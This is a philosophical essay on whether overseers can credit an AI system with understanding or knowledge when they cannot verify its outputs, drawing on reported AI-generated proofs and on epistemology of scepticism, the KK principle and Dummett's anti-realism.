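# Whether AI systems can be credited with understanding when overseers cannot verify their outputs

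## The question and the argument to be tested

AI systems now produce answers that the people responsible for them cannot check. Whether anyone may still say that such a system understands the matter is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. It also matters in practice to whoever must decide what to do with the answer. An overseer is a person or body responsible for judging whether to accept an AI system's output. Verifying an output means establishing that it is correct through a check that does not rely on the system's own claims. Crediting a system with understanding means attributing understanding to it and being entitled to do so.

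Suppose that a mathematics institute has a panel of six number theorists who decide which results the institute will build on. Over two years they have put forty questions to an AI system, and each time it returned a short proof that the panel read and found correct. The forty-first question is an old conjecture about prime numbers. The system answers that the conjecture is true and gives a 30,000-page argument. The lemmas (the smaller results on which the main one rests) refer to one another across thousands of pages, so the panel cannot divide up the reading, and the notation becomes unfamiliar early on. Nobody on the panel can follow the argument, nor can any mathematician they write to, and there is no version that a computer could check. The panel therefore cannot tell whether the argument is sound. We can call this the proof case, although the argument may not be a proof.

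Something close to it happened on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers. He had found it with the help of the company's model Claude. The proof would fill 60,000 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge instead published some 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and the next day declared "full confidence" in the proof. Lean's checker is small, and versions of it exist in several programming languages,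 so a bug in one is unlikely to turn up in another.

That counts as verification, even though no human being could read the code through. The proof case leaves Lean out for this reason: a Lean check would let the panel establish a conclusion whose argument none of them could follow. (Such checks have a gap of their own, because a checker can confirm only what the code states. A Cambridge team found that the Lean code released with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another famous open question, does not match the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports. The team's leader thinks the code probably does contain a solution, only a different one.)

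### Ways an output can resist checking

The most obvious obstacle is length. Someone reading ten pages every day would need more than eight years to finish the panel's 30,000 pages.

Sometimes the overseer cannot see the reasoning behind an output. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. It then withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, according to Hindustan Times. In a milder case, the overseer can see the argument but not how the system arrived at it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* notes that the manuscripts, published that same month, came with summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the 372 families of results, and that those summaries were abridged. This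 hardly matters for a proof, which a reader can check without knowing how it was found, but when a medical recommendation comes with no argument, the hidden reasoning may be most of what there is to check.

An overseer may also lack the expertise to check an output. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who cannot program and so cannot properly check a method that relies on simulation. Bringing in an expert does not always help. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) describes a senior mathematician who found a favourite problem of his among those OpenAI claimed to have solved and tried to read the paper. He told a colleague, who wrote the article, that he would have binned the paper as unintelligible if he had received it as a journal editor.

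Other outputs cannot be checked until the events they predict have happened. A climate simulation may predict that average sea level will rise by 0.44 metres over some period (the figure is from Beisbart (2021), *Opacity thought through*), but nobody can measure the actual rise until the period is over. Some claims can never be checked. A system might state how many raindrops fell on a certain field one morning ten thousand years ago, and if no trace of the number survives, no instrument or expert will ever recover it.

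Only the raindrop claim is unverifiable in principle, meaning that no one could ever check it. The others are unverifiable in practice, meaning that this overseer cannot check them. The panel's conjecture is one of these, since someone may still write a Lean version or find a ten-page proof.

Philosophers of science encountered a related difficulty well before language models. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) discusses simulations whose calculations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce. It defines a process as epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all the epistemically relevant elements of the process (roughly, those that bear on whether the result is justified). A process is essentially opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Opacity is therefore relative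 to an agent. Humphreys notes that one reader of a mathematical proof may count a step as part of the justification while another finds it too trivial to mention. A process that is essentially opaque to humans may still be verifiable in principle, because something else may be able to know what humans cannot. For example, a proof checker can easily check seventeen million lines of Lean, which is too many for a person.

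Beisbart objects that this definition leaves too much open. If a simulation is divided into a few large steps, a scientist may well know how each came out, and the process is then not opaque. It could also be divided into single additions, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. The philosophers Durán and Formanek offered a sharper version, in which a process is opaque to people who cannot access and survey every step of the justification, where surveying means checking by hand. This notion of surveying comes from the debate over the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved using a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations. The panel's 30,000 pages are opaque in this sense. Beisbart finds this version too narrow as well and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise.

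Opacity is different from unverifiability. A system may use an opaque process to find that 8,051 is 83 times 97, and anyone can verify the answer by hand. An overseer may also see every step of a two-line formula that predicts the rainfall of 2060 and still have to wait decades to learn whether the prediction was right.

### Knowing and understanding

To believe something is to take it to be true. A belief is justified when the believer has good grounds for it, as a traveller does when she reads her train's arrival time off the station board rather than guessing. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) uses the traditional analysis of knowledge as its point of comparison. On that analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. If the board gives 4:15, the traveller believes it, and the train is indeed due at 4:15, she knows when it is due. Most philosophers now require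 something more, to exclude people who are right by luck. Almost all agree that knowledge is factive, meaning that nobody can know what is false.

Two of the several kinds of understanding matter here. Understanding-why is understanding why something is the case. A woman whose house burned down because of faulty wiring understands why it burned down if she sees that the wiring caused it, but not if she blames an arsonist. Objectual understanding is understanding of a whole subject matter, such as a chemist's understanding of organic chemistry. Both kinds seem to require more than knowing many facts. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook, and so knows a lot but seems to understand very little.

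The student lacks what is usually called grasp, the ability to see how the parts of a subject depend on one another. A car mechanic has it when she can make sense of an unfamiliar engine and predict how changing one part will affect the rest. Philosophers disagree about whether grasp is anything more than knowledge. Baumberger, in *Types of understanding*, argues that neither understanding-why nor objectual understanding is a form of knowledge, while others hold that either requires only a good enough body of knowledge.

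In the proof case, the question "does the system understand?" is incomplete until we name both the system and the target, as Chen, Grimm and colleagues recommend in *Machine understanding*. The target might be why the conjecture holds, or it might be number theory at large, and plenty of people understand much of number theory without understanding why a particular theorem is true. The system might be the trained model alone, the model with the tools it can call on, or the model and its human users together. Unless otherwise noted, the system in the proof case is the trained model alone, and the target is why the conjecture holds.

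### The argument

The case against crediting the panel's system with understanding runs as follows.

1. The overseers cannot verify the answer.
2. So the answer is not known.
3. What is not known is a matter of ignorance.
4. Whoever is ignorant of a matter does not understand it.
5. So the overseers cannot credit the system with understanding.

Each step has some support. Step 2 has the appeal of the old sceptical idea that nobody knows what nobody can establish. Step 3 follows the philosopher Timothy Williamson's maxim that lack of knowledge is ignorance. Carter, in *Radical Scepticism and the Epistemology of Confusion*, accepts the maxim but restricts it to those capable of knowledge, since a house lacks knowledge but is not ignorant. Step 4 is most natural if understanding is a kind of knowledge.

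Step 2 is unclear about who does not know the answer. It could be the overseers, the system, or everyone. Step 1 is about the overseers and lends most support to the first reading. But the conclusion is about the system, so steps 3 and 4 require that the system does not know. To get from the overseers' ignorance to the system's, the argument needs a further premise, such as that a system knows only what its overseers can verify.

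Hardly anyone would accept such a premise about people. An examiner who reads no Hungarian cannot mark an essay in Hungarian, but this does not show that the candidate knows nothing. A defender of the argument could reply that the examiner already assumes the candidate is capable of knowing things, which is in dispute for an AI system. That reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on the nature of the system rather than on the failed check, and none of the five steps supports a claim about the system's nature.

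Step 5 is ambiguous in a similar way. Saying that overseers cannot credit a system with understanding could mean that it has none, or only that they are not entitled to say it has any, even if it does. The second, weaker conclusion can be argued for without steps 3 and 4, on the grounds that the panel cannot tell whether the answer is right and so is not entitled to say that the system understands. Since the panel also has forty earlier answers as evidence, a defender of this shorter argument must show that only a check of this particular answer could entitle the panel to its judgement.

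### Three questions

Much of the argument's force seems to come from conflating whether the system understands, whether the overseers are justified in saying that it does, and whether the overseers themselves understand.

Chen and colleagues describe two toy programs that help to separate the first two. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. One, LOOK-UP, holds a table of past observations and gets 83% of a test right. The other, EQUATION, computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. It gets only 76% right because the formula ignores air friction. Anyone who thinks that understanding consists in good performance will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects more deeply. Those who think it consists in what a system has inside will treat the scores as indirect evidence and prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance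 depends on time. The two sides can agree on every fact about the programs and still disagree about which one understands. Similarly, the panel can't conclude from forty correct proofs that a system understands until somebody says what the proofs are evidence of, because a system that had stored them from its training data would have returned the same pages.

Whether the overseers themselves understand is a separate question. People who know no physics can rightly say that physicists understand relativity. Heidari and Mohseni consider an AI that understands the world while no human does. They distinguish verified findings, which somebody has checked by methods the scientific community accepts, from understood ones, which members of that community can also explain, defend and contest. By this standard, the Riemann proof was verified within about a day, but mathematicians have barely begun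 to understand it. The same problem arises with less famous results. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, found that an OpenAI proof simplified his own research, but said he did not know whether anyone understood the proof even now, according to a Financial Times report that Vedomosti's *FT* (2026) summarises.

It is harder to say whether overseers can come to understand something by taking a system's word for it. Myles Burnyeat, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held that telling people things does not pass on understanding the way it passes on knowledge. Stephen Grimm counters with the example of a colleague who explains her lateness with the single word "traffic", which is enough for her hearer to understand why she is late. It is enough because the hearer already has the relevant background. The panel has the background to understand the opening chapters of the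 30,000 pages, but perhaps little after them.

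## Whether an answer nobody can check can still be known

Step 2 of the argument goes from "the overseers cannot verify the answer" to "the answer is not known". We don't reason that way in daily life. A woman on a train remembers locking her back door that morning. She can't check from the train, but if the door is locked, most people would say she knows it is. Anyone who defends step 2 therefore has to explain why an unchecked possibility of error rules out knowledge. The best-developed explanations come from the debate over scepticism, the view that we know little or nothing about the world around us.

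### Two sceptical arguments

Sceptics often use the story of a brain in a vat. A supercomputer feeds the brain exactly the experiences an ordinary person has, so everything seems normal to it. Pritchard, in *The Sources of Scepticism*, separates two arguments based on this story that philosophers tend to treat as one. Both concern rationally grounded knowledge, which is knowledge that rests on good reasons. Suppose Ruth believes she has hands. Her belief would be false if she were a brain in a vat.

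The closure-based argument goes like this.

1. Ruth cannot know that she is not a brain in a vat, since everything would seem the same to her if she were.
2. If she cannot know that, she cannot know that she has hands.
3. So she does not know that she has hands.

Premise 2 rests on the closure principle. If someone has rationally grounded knowledge that p, competently deduces q from p, comes to believe q on that basis and still knows p, then she has rationally grounded knowledge that q. If Ruth knew that she had hands, she could deduce that she was not a handless brain and so come to know that too. The principle is hard to give up because competent deduction is one of the best ways we have to extend knowledge.

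The underdetermination-based argument reaches the same conclusion by another route.

1. Ruth's reasons do not favour the belief that she has hands over the hypothesis that she is a brain in a vat.
2. If her reasons do not favour a belief over a hypothesis that she knows to be incompatible with it, the belief is not knowledge.
3. So she does not know that she has hands.

Anyone who denies premise 2 must accept that a person could know she was sitting while admitting that she had no better reason to think so than to think she was standing. Premise 1 rests on what philosophers call the new evil demon intuition. Ruth is in the good case, where her senses work normally, and her twin is in the bad case, the vat. Neither can tell her experiences from the other's, so it seems Ruth cannot have better reasons than her twin.

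The closure principle is more demanding than the underdetermination principle. To know that she has hands, Ruth must know that she is not in a vat under the closure principle, whereas the underdetermination principle requires only that her reasons favour having hands over being in a vat. Pritchard infers that an answer to the argument from one principle may not answer the argument from the other.

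### The same doubts about an AI system

An overseer faces a version of the brain-in-a-vat problem, because a system that knows an answer and one that is right or wrong by accident could produce the same output. In the proof case, the panel could not tell a sound argument from one with a gap on page 19,000.

The closure-based argument then becomes:

1. The panel cannot know that the system is not right or wrong by accident.
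2. If they cannot know that, they cannot know that the system knows the conjecture to be true.
3. So they do not know that the system knows it.

Premise 2 holds because a system that knows something is not right by accident, and the panel can easily draw that inference. The underdetermination-based argument becomes:

1. The panel's reasons do not favour the claim that the system knows over the claim that it is right or wrong by accident.
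2. If their reasons do not favour the claim that the system knows, they do not know that it does.
3. So they do not know that the system knows the conjecture to be true.

Pritchard's distinction matters in this case. The panel has forty earlier proofs, all correct, and a system that was merely lucky would probably have made a mistake by now. That gives the panel some reason to believe the system is competent rather than lucky, which counts against the first premise of the underdetermination argument. The closure argument is harder to answer this way, because the panel may have that reason and still not know that luck played no part.

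Both conclusions are about what the panel knows of the system, which is separate from whether the panel knows that the conjecture is true. A system can be right by accident only if the conjecture is true, so the possibility that it was right by accident gives no reason to doubt the conjecture. To show that the panel does not know the conjecture is true, a sceptic has to appeal to the possibility that the answer is wrong. The panel might also know that the conjecture is true from a colleague's ten-page proof, yet have no idea whether the system knows it.

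Neither argument bears on what the system itself knows. The example of the examiner who reads no Hungarian suggested this, and epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, makes it precise. Williamson (2014) explains in *Knowledge First* that logicians often give each agent a separate "accessibility relation". A possible situation is accessible to an agent if everything the agent actually knows would be true in it, and the agent knows p if p is true in every situation accessible to that agent. Which situations are accessible to the system therefore depends on what the system knows, not on what the panel knows. To show that the system lacks knowledge, the sceptic needs a separate argument, with a good case and a bad case for the system.

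### Evidence in the good case and the bad case

Williamson's reply to the sceptic starts from the view that knowing is itself a state of mind and that we should explain believing through it. On the traditional picture, believing is the state of mind, and knowing is that state plus conditions outside the mind, such as truth. Williamson compares knowing to doing something and believing to trying to do it. Someone's scheme for getting rich may fail while accidents make him rich anyway, and a belief can likewise turn out true without being knowledge.

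People have reacted to this view very differently. Williamson (2022), in *Where Did It Come From?*, recalls a talk he gave in New Mexico in 1994. One philosopher there said he would give up philosophy if he thought Williamson was right that knowledge has no analysis. A professor of English in the audience seemed to wonder why anybody needed a paper to show that knowing is a mental state.

The usual objection to counting knowledge as a mental state is that mental states have to be inside the head. Ruth and her twin in the vat could have the same brain states, yet only Ruth knows that she has hands. Williamson replies that we already accept mental states that depend on the outside world. Suppose tigers never evolved on some planet, but people there use the word "tiger" for a different species that looks just the same. Those people do not believe that there are tigers, even if nothing inside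 them differs from what is inside us. If what someone believes can depend on her surroundings, so can whether she knows it.

Williamson (2009) says in *Probability and Danger* that a person's total evidence consists of all the facts they know and nothing else. When physicists cite evidence for a theory, they cite public facts that bear on it and hardly ever facts about their own present experiences.

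If evidence is knowledge, then Ruth's evidence includes the fact that she has hands, and her twin's does not. This gives Ruth a reason that favours having hands over being in a vat, so the first premise of the underdetermination argument is false in the good case. The first premise of the closure argument is also false in that case, since Ruth can deduce from what she knows that she is not a handless brain. Both arguments can therefore be rejected without giving up either of Pritchard's principles.

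Williamson rejects the objection that the two cases can't differ in evidence if nobody can tell them apart. He argues that only Ruth's twin, in the vat, is unable to tell. For all the twin knows, she is in the good case, but Ruth, who is in the good case, knows something that would be false in the vat. Similarly, a dreamer often cannot tell that he is not awake, but it doesn't follow that a person who is awake cannot tell that he is.

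The same reply can be made for the panel's system. If the system reached the conjecture by sound steps from things it knew, those steps are part of its evidence, and a system that produced a convincing imitation would lack that evidence. This holds whether or not the panel can follow the steps.

The length of the argument raises a separate worry. Suppose that the 30,000 pages contain 300,000 steps and that the system has a one in 100,000 chance of going wrong at each. The chance that every step is right is then only about 5%. Williamson discusses cases like this, in which many small risks add up to a large one, and holds that competent deduction still extends knowledge. He thinks that knowledge requires safety, roughly that one could not easily have been wrong, and that safety is not a matter of probability. On this view, one can sometimes know truths that are objectively improbable. Many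 people will find that hard to accept about a proof with a 95% chance of containing a mistake. Those who reject it can say that the system fails to know the conclusion, but their reason is the system's error rate, not the panel's inability to check the proof.

### Knowing without being able to tell that one knows

One might accept all this and still think that a knower must be able to tell that she knows. *Luminosity Regained*, which disagrees with Williamson on this subject, defines a condition as luminous if and only if, in every case in which it obtains, one is in a position to know that it obtains. Pain and the way things appear to us are traditional candidates. Williamson argues that hardly any conditions are luminous.

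His argument works for anything that changes gradually, including how well a reader follows a text. Suppose one of the number theorists reads the 30,000 pages in order, asking herself on each page whether she finds it clear. She finds the first page clear and the last one impenetrable, but the difficulty grows so slowly that she never notices a difference between one page and the next. The argument involves two claims.

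1. If she knows on one page that she finds it clear, then she also finds the next page clear.
2. Whenever she finds a page clear, she knows that she does.

Claim 1 expresses what Williamson calls a margin for error. If she did not find the next page clear, even though it feels practically the same to her, her confidence about this page would be right only by luck. Claim 2 follows from luminosity, because she is considering the question on every page. She finds page 1 clear, so by claim 2 she knows that she does, and so by claim 1 she finds page 2 clear. Repeating these steps implies that she finds page 30,000 clear, but she finds that page impenetrable. Williamson keeps claim 1 and rejects claim 2, so there is a page that she finds clear without being in a position to know that she does.

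A defender of luminosity can attack claim 1 instead. If judging a page clear is part of finding it clear, then the judgement and the clarity could end on the same page, and her last confident judgement need not have been lucky. This is plausible for clarity and perhaps for pain, but less plausible for knowing, which depends on much besides the knower's judgement that she knows.

The KK principle, the claim that knowing is luminous, holds that whoever knows something is in a position to know that they know it. In *Very Improbable Knowing*, Williamson (2013) takes up an old example against it, the unconfident examinee, who answers questions on English history and thinks he is guessing. His answers are correct, and they come from lessons he has completely forgotten. He seems to know the history without being able to tell that he does. However, anyone who thinks knowledge requires reasons one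 can reflect on will deny that he knows it, so Williamson offers another example that does not depend on whether we credit the examinee with knowledge.

A woman looks across a room at a dial with a single hand and no markings. The hand can point to any of 60 evenly spaced positions, which we can number from 0 to 59. She can tell where it points only to within k positions on either side. Let k be 10, and let the hand point to position 20. She can rule out 5 and 40, but she can't rule out any of the 2k + 1 = 21 positions from 10 to 30. So the strongest thing she knows about the hand is that it is somewhere from 10 to 30. Call this claim P.

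Wherever the hand is, she cannot rule out its true position or the ten on either side, 21 positions in all. She knows P only if all of these lie between 10 and 30, which requires the hand to be at exactly 20. If it were at 21, she could not rule out 31, and if it were at 19, she could not rule out 9, so in either case she would not know P.

Her evidence leaves 21 equally likely positions, and she knows P at only one of them. The probability on her evidence that she knows P is therefore 1/(2k + 1) = 1/21, a little under 5%. Yet she does know P, and P is certain on her evidence. If the dial were finer and her margin covered 100 positions either side, the probability would be 1/201. A stricter standard for knowledge would make k larger and the probability smaller still, until k covered the whole dial and she learned nothing by looking.

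She can know that she knows weaker things, such as that the hand is somewhere from 0 to 40. She would know this with the hand anywhere from 10 to 30, and she knows that the hand is in that range, so she knows that she knows it. Each further level of knowledge requires another margin of ten positions. The Poussin painting on the cover of *Knowledge and Its Limits*, the book in which Williamson first set out his approach, illustrates the structure. In it a woman sees a man and the man sees a corpse, but the woman does not see the corpse. Similarly, with the hand at 20, the watcher cannot rule out 30, and with the hand at 30 she could not rule out 40, but at 20 she can rule out 40.

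*Random and Systematic Error in the Puzzle of the Unmarked Clock* objects that Williamson needs non-standard assumptions about what otherwise looks like an ordinary case of observational error. Some of his simplifications are unrealistic. For instance, the watcher knows exactly how wide her margin is, which nobody does. When Williamson lets the margin vary, and assumes that it is as likely to be narrower than its actual width as wider, he can show only that the probability that she knows is at most one half. In another version, he adds the apparent position of the hand, which she knows perfectly, and he again gets 1/(2k + 1).

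More generally, Williamson's *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* considers a family of models that treat every position on the dial alike and in which the observer learns something, but not everything, from looking. Under a few further conditions, the KK principle fails in all of them. Williamson acknowledges that the principle has recent defenders, among them Greco, Stalnaker, and Das and Salow, some of whom share much of his general outlook. So the figure of 1/21 is specific to one simple model, while the conclusion that a person can know something without being in a position to know that she knows it has broader support but remains disputed.

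In these models, the knower already knows every logical consequence of what she knows. As Williamson points out, anyone who knows that 2 + 2 = 4 would then also know Fermat's Last Theorem. The models therefore cannot represent a panel that is ignorant of a mathematical truth, which matters for the proof case. Williamson replies that poor logic does not make up for poor eyesight, so if a perfect reasoner can know something without knowing that she knows it, the rest of us can too. That seems right, but it means that the clock bears most directly on ordinary matters of fact, such as whether a particular system reasoned soundly, and only by analogy on the conjecture.

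If the watcher can know where the hand is even when her own evidence makes it 95% likely that she doesn't know, it would be strange to say that she knows only if an onlooker can confirm it. The defender of step 2 makes the same demand of the AI system. But the clock example gives no reason to believe that any particular system does know.

### What an overseer can know about what the system knows

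So a system might know something that its overseers cannot verify. But overseers who can draw a simple inference could not know that the system knows a conjecture is true and still have no idea whether it is true, because only true things can be known.

Suppose that the overseer knows that the system knows p. Knowledge is factive, so if the system knows p, then p is true. The overseer knows this about knowledge, as anyone does who understands the word. She can put the two together and deduce p, and by the closure principle she then knows p. With K for "knows", s for the system and o for the overseer, the reasoning is:

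1. K_o K_s p (the supposition)
2. K_o (if K_s p, then p) (she knows that knowledge is factive)
3. So she can deduce p, which gives K_o p.

It follows that if the overseer cannot know p, she cannot know that the system knows p. If the panel cannot check the conjecture, they can know that the system knows it only if they can know the conjecture in some other way, such as by trusting the system's answer.

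The overseer's reasoning uses the closure principle, as the sceptic's did. Anyone who rejects the principle to escape the sceptic must either find another way to block the inference from "I know that it knows p" to "I know p" or accept the strange panel.

The limit does not apply to a weaker kind of knowledge about the system, which is knowing that it knows whether something is true. For example, an AI system might read a sensor on a valve in a sealed tank. The overseer knows that the sensor works and that the system reads it correctly, but she has not yet heard the result. The system knows the valve's position whichever it is, so the overseer knows that the system knows whether the valve is open. She does not know that the system knows the valve is open, because for all she knows it is shut. She can deduce only that the valve is either open or shut, which she already knew.

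The system now displays the word "open". If the overseer also knows that the display matches what the system knows, she can work out that the valve is open. Similarly, once the system has told the panel that the conjecture is true, they can know that it is, provided they know both that the system knows whether it is true and that its answer reports what it knows. If they still cannot know the conjecture, they must not know one of these two things. They may doubt the system's ability or doubt that it says what it knows.

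### When the overseer cannot tell which case she is in

The obvious complaint about Williamson's reply to the sceptic is that it doesn't help the person who needs it. According to the reply, Ruth's evidence rules out the vat if she is in the good case, but she wanted to know whether she is in the good case.

Williamson replies that no worthwhile standard could meet the demand behind this complaint. People are not always in a position to know whether they have kept a promise, but nobody concludes that keeping promises doesn't matter. If the argument about luminosity works, no non-trivial standard guarantees that people can know whether they have met it, even if the standard concerns only how things seem. In Williamson's example, it is rational for Hamlet to do a certain thing if and only if he knows p, and Hamlet is clear about this. He does know p, but it is almost certain on his evidence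 that he doesn't. Williamson concludes that it is rational for Hamlet to act, and that if he holds back, he has a good excuse but no justification. Hamlet is in a bad predicament, but Williamson sees no reason to expect a theory of knowledge to keep rational people out of such predicaments.

This is a fair answer to someone who wants a guarantee. But the panel may want only a way to tell good cases from bad ones, and here their position is worse than Ruth's. An example from Ichikawa, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to Williamson's approach, shows why. Angelina sees stubble on Edwin's face and infers that he hasn't shaved today. A sceptic might suggest that Edwin doesn't exist and an evil demon is causing her experience. Ichikawa replies that her evidence includes what she actually sees, and she couldn't be seeing Edwin's stubble if the demon story were true. But suppose that Edwin shaved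 this morning and then used a tonic that makes stubble grow back very fast. That possibility is compatible with what Angelina sees, and Ichikawa accepts it as a legitimate challenge to her inference.

The panel's situation is like the tonic case. They see a verdict and many pages, and they would see much the same if the argument had a gap. If they do know the conjecture by some route, it is part of their evidence, but they cannot cite it as evidence that they have such a route. Williamson's reply is therefore more useful to the system, which may have gone through a sound argument step by step, than to overseers who have only its output. It shows that the sceptical arguments have a false premise if the panel is in the good case, but the panel needs other reasons to think that they are in it.

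Other philosophers would reject Williamson's account of evidence. In a published debate with him, Trent Dougherty and Patrick Rysiew defend an "experience-first" view, on which our basic evidence is our experience. If someone says she saw a bear and is asked how she knows, she may answer that she saw a large animal with black fur. If she is asked again, she can eventually say only how things looked to her, and they think the demand for evidence stops there. On this view, Ruth and her twin have the same basic evidence.

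Williamson denies that the demand stops there. Someone may say that two complicated figures look exactly the same shape to her, then notice a difference when a friend points it out. The figures may well have looked slightly different to her all along. If people can be wrong about how things look to them, they can need evidence for that too. Ichikawa makes a similar point with a "superdemon", who gives Angelina false beliefs about her own experiences. An experience-first philosopher has to say that the superdemon does not threaten what Angelina knows about her experiences, but then it is hard to see why the ordinary demon should threaten what she knows about Edwin.

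Dougherty and Rysiew also object to Williamson's account of the bad case. He holds that a belief is fully justified only if it is knowledge, so Ruth's twin in the vat has an excuse for believing that she has hands but no justification. They imagine a walker who has received a perfectly forged permit to enter protected land. An officer spots the forgery and escorts her out. They think it natural to say that she was justified in going in, whereas on Williamson's view she was unjustified throughout and merely blameless. A panel that built on a flawed argument after forty sound ones would be much like the walker. Ordinary usage seems to favour Dougherty and Rysiew, although Williamson can reply that ordinary speakers often fail to distinguish justifications from excuses.

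Some philosophers who treat justification as more basic than knowledge say that a belief is justified if it is probable enough on the evidence. The clock example is a problem for this view. Consider the claim "the hand is somewhere from 10 to 30, and I do not know that it is". On the watcher's evidence, the first half is certain and the second half has a probability of 20/21, so the whole claim is about 95% probable. If 90% were enough for justification, she would be justified in believing it, which is absurd. Raising the threshold to 99% doesn't help, because the same problem arises with a finer dial. This objection applies only to views that set a threshold below certainty, and many defenders of justification do not set one.

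None of these rivals supports step 2. Dougherty and Rysiew think Ruth knows she has hands if her experience is connected to the world in the right way, and they do not require that anyone be able to verify the connection. A philosopher can reject everything Williamson says about evidence and still agree that people know some things they cannot check.

Knowledge-first philosophers do not all follow Williamson on justification either. In *Knowledge-First Epistemology* (2025), Simion argues that practices tend to aim at the most valuable thing they can realistically achieve. Driving, for example, aims to get people to their destination in a reasonable time, because teleporting them is impossible and leaving them a mile short is not much use. She thinks inquiry aims at knowledge, which is worth more than a merely true belief and is usually easy to get by looking or by listening to what other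 people tell us. On this view, producing knowledge is the function of inquiry, just as pumping blood is the function of the heart.

On Simion's account, a belief is justified if it comes from a properly functioning capacity for generating knowledge. A healthy heart can fail to circulate blood if an artery has been cut, and it seems a capacity for knowledge could likewise work properly and still produce a false belief. If so, she can say that the panel with the flawed argument was justified, or at least could have been, without making experience the foundation of evidence.

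Simion also says that beliefs usually amount to knowledge when suitable processes form them in a friendly environment, and that our ordinary environment is extremely friendly. If an overseer believes an answer because a system gave it, whether the overseer knows it depends on whether the system's answers are a friendly environment. Simion's account suggests that this question is more useful to overseers than whether they can rule out every bad case. The system's answers might be a friendly environment when they are short proofs in number theory, but not when they are arguments of 30,000 pages.

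## Whether understanding is possible where no check is possible

Nobody can check how many raindrops fell on a particular field one morning ten thousand years ago. If an AI system says the number was odd, perhaps nobody can know whether it is right. Some philosophers have held the stronger view that there is nothing to understand in such a claim.

Verificationism is the view that every meaningful statement can be verified. The logical positivists of the early twentieth century held that a statement gets its meaning from the conditions that would verify it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001), one of them, Rudolf Carnap, thought that both "the external world is real" and its denial were "devoid of cognitive content". If the raindrop claim also lacked cognitive content, neither the system nor anyone else could understand it.

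But somebody standing in the field that morning could have counted the drops, given enough patience and equipment. A verificationist who accepts this kind of check will say the claim is meaningful. One who requires a check that somebody could still make has to say the claim lost its meaning when the last trace of the number disappeared, which is hard to believe.

### Dummett's manifestation argument

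The British philosopher Michael Dummett's subtler argument starts from how people use language. A sentence's truth condition is what must be the case for it to be true. Realists, in Dummett's sense, hold that a truth condition can be met even if nobody could ever find out. Dummett asked what it could mean to grasp such a condition. Raatikainen (2010), in *The Semantic Realism/Anti-Realism Dispute and Knowledge of Meanings*, divides Dummett's argument into three parts.

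1. Whatever belongs to a sentence's meaning must show in how people use the sentence. If a speaker privately attached something more to it, her hearers could never pick that up.
2. Understanding cannot always consist in being able to state meanings, because then nobody could learn a first language. At bottom it must be implicit knowledge, and we can credit someone with implicit knowledge only if it makes an observable difference to what she does.
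3. Nothing a speaker does could fully display her grasp of a condition that can hold without anyone being able to recognise that it holds.

Someone can show that she understands "it is raining" by saying it when it rains and taking it back when the rain stops. No one has a similar occasion to use the raindrop claim. Dummett raised the same difficulty about learning when he asked how a child could learn to connect a sentence with a state of affairs that even adults cannot detect.

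According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)*, Dummett held that understanding a sentence is being able to recognise what would count as evidence for or against it. A person could have that ability with the raindrop claim, since she would recognise a reliable tally from that morning as evidence if one turned up. Dummett gave up the guarantee that the claim is either true or false, but he did not conclude that nobody understands such sentences. So even if his argument about what understanding consists in succeeds, it does not rule out a system understanding the claim.

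### Realist replies

The most common realist reply is that we understand a sentence by understanding its words and how they fit together. We know what raindrops, fields and odd numbers are, and we know how to talk about the past. Alvarado (2006), in *Manifestation and Compositionality*, argues that Dummett's followers need a similar account. A language has infinitely many sentences, so no speaker could show that she understands each one by using it. The demand that understanding show in use must therefore apply to words and ways of combining them, and people regularly use "odd" and "raindrop" correctly.

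The philosopher Neil Tennant, who defends a view like Dummett's, objects that some part of an uncheckable sentence must make it uncheckable. In arithmetic, that part may be the phrase "every number". Mathematicians show that they understand the phrase by recognising proofs, but Gödel's incompleteness results rule out assuming that every arithmetical claim has either a proof or a disproof. Tennant infers that the ability to recognise proofs cannot give every such claim a definite truth value. Alvarado answers that the realist claims only that the parts of a sentence let us grasp what its truth would involve, not that they give us a way to find out whether it is true. Demanding such a method as well assumes Dummett's account of understanding, which is the point in dispute. Alvarado's answer seems right, and it matters for the proof case if the panel's conjecture is about every prime number.

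Understanding also shows in inference. Someone who understands that an odd number of drops fell will infer that at least one fell, that the drops could not be sorted into pairs with none left over, and that one more would have made the number even. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point with dinosaurs. Most people find it trivial that the number of dinosaurs that ever lived was either odd or even. There was some definite number, and every whole number is one or the other, so one of the two claims is true, although we will almost certainly never learn which. People could acquire the idea of a truth that nobody can check through reasoning like this. Dummett's followers can still ask what entitles us to assume that there was a definite number. They regard our confidence about such things as a sign that we have extended the notion of truth too far, but they must then explain how science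 has done so well while relying on that mistake.

John McDowell replies, in an argument HosseinKhani discusses, that people show that they grasp these truth conditions simply by asserting such sentences in suitable circumstances, as they ordinarily do.

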